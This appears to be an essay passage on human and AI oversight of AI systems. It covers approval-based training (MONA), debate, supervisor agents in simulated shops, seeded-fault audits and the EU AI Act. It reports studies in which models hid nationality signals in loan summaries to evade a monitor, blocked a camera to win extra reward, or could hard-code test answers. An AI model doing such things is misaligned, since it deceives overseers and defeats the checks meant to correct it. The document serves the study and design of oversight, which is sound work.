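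With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher, whom the biased data favoured, the summary presented the finances as sound. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary described the same finances as worrying. Swapping nationalities greatly reduced the model's score, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality.

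With MONA, the score was about 0.4 and swapping nationalities made no difference. Both methods used the same monitor and rewards, but under MONA the summary no longer received reward for leading to a correct loan decision.

The hidden signals returned when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on results. They gave each summary to a separate, fixed model, which made the loan decision, and rewarded the summary if the decision was correct. The system being trained soon learned to influence that model through tone. The overseer therefore has to judge whether an action looks sensible rather than wait to see whether it works.

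MONA doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step. In a coding task, for example, a model could write a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. The system also still has an incentive to make a single action look better to the overseer than it is.

The quality of the overseer's forecasts matters too. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined a simple game in which an agent should push one box into a hole, but can get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the MONA team's released data, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect forecasts, these figures were 0% and 99.9%.

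When Heath replaced the perfect forecasts with a learned overseer, the best agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at everything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and longer training might have produced more success, more cheating or both.

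### What approval training gives up

A system trained only on foreseen approval has no incentive to learn strategies that its overseer can't follow, whether harmful or good. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach with MONA, because the move's value surprised people. Missing that move would have been a small loss, since KataGo rates other moves about as highly. Missing a medical treatment that works for reasons no doctor has thought of could be a much greater one.

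Overseers can often recognise and approve a good plan that they wouldn't have thought of, so MONA can produce systems that do better than their overseers. Farquhar and colleagues prove a limited version of this. They show that the trained system does at least as well as an expert if the approval score for each action correctly measures how well the expert would do from that point on.

The threshold for making this sacrifice is the same as for accepting a single recommendation. If training can't separate good strategies from bad ones, and a bad one does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, discouraging every strategy the overseer can't follow makes sense unless more than 90% of those strategies are good.

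Developers have less reason to make this sacrifice when a reliable check exists. The score in Go and Lean's check of a proof are hard to fake, so a system can learn from them even if nobody understands its methods. MONA is more useful when a bad result can look good. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of the time because those systems could do only limited harm. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so that argument is weaker now.

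MONA should also change how an overseer reacts to surprises. A system trained this way was not rewarded for learning brilliant strategies that its overseer can't understand. If the overseer is still baffled by a proposal after the system explains it, a malfunction is more likely than it would be for a system trained on results.

### Can AI help overseers recognise more?

One reply is that developers can keep more of the good strategies by helping overseers understand them. An AI could criticise a proposed action, or two AIs could argue for and against it, before the overseer decides whether to approve.

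Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. People answered questions about stories they couldn't read. Two AI debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could quote from it. People who judged these debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people with no help.

The help may become less effective as systems get stronger. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied games in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one. They estimated that oversight of a system 400 Elo points ahead would succeed about 52% of the time in debate, but only about 10% when the overseer had to find a flaw deliberately hidden in code.

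More recent cases, such as Astra's corrections to the physicists' answer key and the AI-written Lean proofs, show that AI can help people recognise insights they would have missed. In both cases, the AI provided something that people or a program could check. Reasoning that people can only read may not help in the same way, and it didn't protect the physicians who received a language model's biased answers.

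Assistance can also bring back the problem that MONA is meant to remove. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market, where traders bet on how much reward an action will lead to. In the loan task, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would lead to that reward. Letting the system explain its own action carries a similar risk, because training may reward it for being persuasive.

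An AI's help may lead an overseer to approve more bad plans as well as more good ones, as can happen with any measure that makes people more willing to accept advice. To learn whether critiques help, developers should test them both on plans they already know to be bad and on good plans that overseers tend to reject.

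## Auditing whether deference is deserved

An organisation that has trained its people or models to defer at the right times still has to check whether they do. Each recommendation is either sound or faulty, and the overseer either accepts or overrides it. Overrides are the easiest outcome to count, but the total includes both faulty recommendations the overseer caught and sound ones the overseer rejected by mistake.

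Suppose three overseers each handle 1,000 recommendations. In each set, 100 are faulty and 100 look strange, and 50 are both.

| Overseer | Sound, accepted | Sound, rejected | Faulty, accepted | Faulty, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each case well | 890 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Rejects whatever looks strange | 850 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

Three hypothetical overseers each review 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them faulty, and override 10% of the total. The first accepts 10% of the faulty recommendations, the second 50% and the third 90%. If accepting a sound recommendation gains one unit and accepting a faulty one loses nine, the first overseer gains 800 units, the second gains 400, and the third gains nothing, the same as someone who accepts everything.

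An auditor therefore needs the miss rate, which is the share of faulty recommendations that the overseer accepts, and the false-rejection rate, which is the share of sound ones that the overseer rejects. The auditor should calculate both separately for surprising recommendations. The second overseer rejects only 6% of all sound recommendations, but that 6% includes every sound one that looked surprising.

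In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish error detection from "synergy", which also requires the overseer to trust the system when it is working well. They warn that overseers can introduce their own errors. An audit that counts only the faults people catch will miss those errors.

### Replaying an agent's actions

To fill in the table, an auditor has to know what would have happened if the overseer had decided differently. With software, the auditor can sometimes go back and try the other decision. Canale and Soulis (2026) did this in *ReplayRCA* with AI models that supervised AI agents in a simulated online shop. The agents had tasks such as calculating refunds for late deliveries or handling a product recall. The tasks contained traps, such as an outdated policy or two customers with the same name, and a program checked the results, including each refund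 to the cent.

The supervisor saw each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email to a customer, before it took effect. It could let the action go ahead or replace it with another, but it could intervene only once per run and couldn't send the agent instructions. The 87 runs averaged 17 such decisions each. The supervisor didn't know that 62 of the runs were heading for failure and 25 for success.

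After an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its exact state just before that point. The agent continued five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own original action. The effect of the intervention is

(share of successes after the supervisor's action) − (share of successes after the original action)

The second term keeps a supervisor from getting credit for recoveries the agent would have made without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from a random step and repeated the agent's own action, 28% of the attempts succeeded.

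### What the supervisors missed and what they broke

| Supervisor | Failing runs with no intervention | Interventions in succeeding runs | Gain in success on failing runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 points | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 points | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 points | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 points | 19.7 |
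| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 points | 18.1 |

The net score is an average over all 87 runs, minus five points for each intervention.

Together, the supervisors intervened in 306 of 310 failing runs and only 17 of 125 succeeding ones. But their interventions raised the success rate on failing runs by only 31–46 points, because a supervisor has to recognize when to intervene and also choose a replacement that works.

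When GPT-6.1 Sol supervised live runs that ended in failure, 81% of its interventions made the agent look up a document or an order instead of correcting the pending action. The interventions tended to come early, and the agent could still make the same mistake later. In a separate test, Sol saw whole runs that it knew had failed and could replace one action anywhere in them. Its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, among the best results of 13 models. Of the four models that took both tests, only Sol did clearly worse as a live supervisor, but an organisation that chose a supervisor for how well it explained past failures could easily have picked Sol.

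Interventions in succeeding runs did no measurable harm on average. In most of them, the supervisor replaced the agent's refund or email with its own, and the agent still finished the task. The clearest harm came in the test on whole runs. One agent had failed because an email to a customer was missing or incomplete. Seven models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with once in five with its original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the refund just before the email from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent then failed all five times, compared with twice in five with the original refund. Without the replay of the original refund, the change would have looked useless rather than harmful.

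False alarms would matter more in normal use, where fewer runs fail. If 5% of runs were heading for failure and Luna's rates stayed the same, it would intervene in 50 failing runs and about 300 good ones out of every 1,000. At five points per intervention, Luna would roughly break even. This estimate is rough because Luna's false-alarm rate comes from only 25 runs.

The study is also limited because it used one simulated company, and one small agent produced 41 of the 62 failures. The agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. The checking program accepted only the expected result, so an agent that found a better solution would have been marked as failing. ReplayRCA therefore measures how well supervisors deal with faults but not whether they accept insights.

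### Seeding known faults

An organisation can insert known faults into an overseer's normal work and count how many the overseer catches. It can do this even where decisions can't be rerun, as in a hospital, which can't return a patient to an earlier state to try another dose. Airports have long used this method in threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again with the added image removed.

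*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners whose seeded scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. However, screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the seeded ones. Seeded scores are therefore better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real threats they will stop.

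One likely reason is that some seeded threats look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

Faulty AI recommendations invented for a test could be too easy to spot, so it is better to take them from the system's own past failures. The good and bad examples should also come from the same source. In ReplayRCA, most of the successful runs came from a strong agent that produced none of the failing ones, so a supervisor could have scored well by recognising that agent's style. Canale and Soulis checked this using extra successes from the weaker agents. The supervisors raised false alarms on 8% of the weaker agents' successes and 18% of the stronger agent's.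 If they had been relying on style, they would have raised more false alarms on the weaker agents' successes.

Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce this effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. If seeding is permanent, the extra vigilance is a benefit, but a one-week audit will make overseers look more careful than they are the rest of the year.

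The immediate feedback also carries a risk. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only artificial threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the system added no threat to it. When faults are seeded in AI advice, the software should withdraw each one as soon as the overseer has decided, so that the fault never takes effect.

### Seeding sound advice that looks wrong

A screener who reported every bag would catch every seeded threat. The system that Buser and colleagues studied couldn't measure false alarms, because screeners also reject bags for other reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. At an airport, people would soon notice the long queue that such a screener caused. But if an overseer rejects all strange advice from an AI, people may never notice, because they don't see the insights that were lost.

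The remedy is to seed recommendations that look wrong but have turned out to be right. These could be medical scans on which specialists disagreed with the AI until a tissue sample proved it correct, or physics problems like those on which GPT-6 Astra contradicted the experts' answer key and was right. The proof has to come from something other than expert opinion, or the test will reward overseers for sharing the experts' blind spots. The examples also can't be famous, since no Go professional would now reject AlphaGo's move 37.

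Each of these cases needs a faulty counterpart that looks about as strange. Otherwise an overseer can pass by judging strangeness alone, as a doctor could have done in the sepsis simulation. Suppose the test has 50 sound cases and 50 faulty ones, all equally strange. An overseer who accepts or rejects all of them is right 50 times out of 100. One who rejects 40 of the faulty cases and accepts 35 of the sound ones is right 75 times.

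Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a faulty recommendation does compared with the good a sound one does. If the two are equal, this overseer gains 35 units and loses 10, which is better than rejecting every strange recommendation and gaining nothing. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the overseer gains 35 units and loses 90, and would do better to reject every strange recommendation until they can tell sound ones from faulty ones more reliably.

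### How many seeded cases are enough

If an overseer misses a share m of n seeded faults, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(m(1 − m) / n)

This formula doesn't work when the overseer misses none, so the table's last column gives the highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time.

| Seeded faults | Margin if the miss rate is 20% | Highest plausible miss rate after a perfect score |
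|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±25 points | 26% |
| 30 | ±14 points | 10% |
| 60 | ±10 points | 5% |
| 250 | ±5 points | 1.2% |
| 1,500 | ±2 points | 0.2% |

Ten cases are nearly useless for estimating an error rate, but about 60 are enough for a rough estimate. Estimating the false-rejection rate for strange advice takes about 60 more. If a person handles 100 recommendations a day and 2% are seeded, split evenly between the two kinds, collecting 60 of each takes 60 working days. An AI overseer can work through them all at once.

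Comparing individual screeners can take more seeded images. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck. They recommend at least 0.8 when scores have consequences for individuals. Reaching that level took 159 images per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, because the average score had risen above 90% and screeners had become harder to tell apart. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners saw fewer images than they needed. European rules require retraining for screeners whose scores are too low, so at airports that show too few images, some of those sent for retraining have probably just been unlucky.

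Adding more cases to an audit doesn't help with kinds of faults that nobody thought to include. An overseer who catches every misplaced decimal point may still miss a dose that is wrong because the program misread the patient's history.

### When nobody sees the outcome of rejected advice

Ordinary records fill in only half of the four-outcome table, because an organisation can often learn how accepted advice turned out but rarely learns what rejected advice would have done. The first overseer in the example accepted 900 recommendations, 10 of them faulty, and rejected 100. From these records alone, the miss rate could be anywhere from 9% (10 out of 110), if all the rejected recommendations were faulty, to 100% (10 out of 10), if none were.

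The study of bail judges could avoid this problem because the court assigned cases almost at random. Where mistakes do little harm, an organisation can create its own evidence by adopting a random sample of the advice its overseers reject. If it tries 10 rejected recommendations and four turn out to be sound, the true share could be from 12% to 74%. If it tries 100 and 40 are sound, the range narrows to 30–50%.

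Where mistakes are dangerous, a second reviewer can judge a sample of the rejected advice without knowing the first reviewer's decision. This will catch careless rejections, but the second reviewer may reject a real insight for the same reason as the first, so it makes sense to keep rejected advice on file and reconsider it when new evidence arrives.

When overseers accept advice, they also don't see how their own choice would have turned out. A good result doesn't prove that the advice was an insight, since their own choice might have worked as well or better. Overseers should therefore write down their choice before they see the recommendation, at least in a sample of cases. The auditor can then concentrate on the cases in which advice changed the decision.

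### Testing again after an update

A miss rate describes a particular system and a particular overseer, so a change to either can make it obsolete. Canale and Soulis point out that models served over the internet change over time, while users can keep an open-weight model fixed. Even the same model could become a weaker overseer if a company lowered its reasoning setting to save money. When Claude Haiku 5.5 corrected failed runs, it raised the success rate by 47.4 points at its maximum reasoning setting and 32.3 at "high".

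Detecting a small decline takes many cases. If an overseer used to catch 90% of faults and now catches 80%, an auditor needs about 200 seeded faults before the update and 200 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop. Some of the later cases should come from the new system's own failures, because the auditor can't learn from the old cases how people cope with new kinds of fault.

Those failures become harder to find as systems improve. Canale and Soulis tried to collect some from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but it produced only three repeatable failures in 210 attempts at 70 tasks, and none were stable enough to use. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had produced 21 usable failures on the first 20 of those tasks. Auditors of a strong system may have to use failures from weaker systems, and those failures could be easier to spot.

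### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including some used in recruitment, education and migration. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any situation, and to bring the system to a safe stop. The law requires all of these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

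None of this applied as of December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covers quality management.

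Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but not that anyone measure whether their overrides are right. It sets no acceptable miss rate, and it mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion. The omission is understandable in a law about preventing harm, but a doctor who wrongly rejects an AI's correct diagnosis can also harm the patient.

The AI Act's wording on automation bias is also weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts the duty on providers without adequately addressing how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. Awareness may not be enough, since noticing the AI's mistakes didn't remove the bias in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments.

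In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) find that the Act gives providers little practical guidance, and they offer a checklist of questions for recruitment systems. Seeded tests that include both faulty recommendations and sound but strange ones would give regulators something more concrete to ask for.

### Approvals that nobody reads

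A legal right to override an AI does little good if the overseer has stopped paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents are making this more likely. Agents ask for permission so often that users begin to approve requests without reading them closely. They also produce plans, messages and tool calls faster than anyone can review. Experienced programmers take shortcuts to keep up, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

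People who no longer do the work themselves lose the skills they need to notice mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could reinforce behaviour that overseers should have stopped.

The workload alone makes the argument plausible. ReplayRCA averages 17 irreversible actions per run, so a person who supervised 20 runs a day would have to make 340 decisions. At 30 seconds each, the approvals would take almost three hours. But some of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from users' own reports or from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and doesn't show how many bad actions tired overseers approved.

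Approval requests seeded with faults could measure whether overseers miss more as a shift goes on. If an overseer misses 10% of seeded faults in the first hour and 40% in the fourth, seeding about 32 faults in each of those hours would usually be enough to detect the difference. The organisation could then shorten shifts or require approval for fewer actions. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating overseers, adding deliberate pauses and giving people practice at the underlying work.

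An AI supervisor could also check every action before a person does. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, did about as well at this as any supervisor in ReplayRCA. But if 10 of 1,000 actions are faulty and the AI stops nine of them, the person reviewing the rest has one fault to find among 991 actions. People are bad at finding targets that rare, so the better the AI supervisor is, the more the person needs seeded faults to stay alert.
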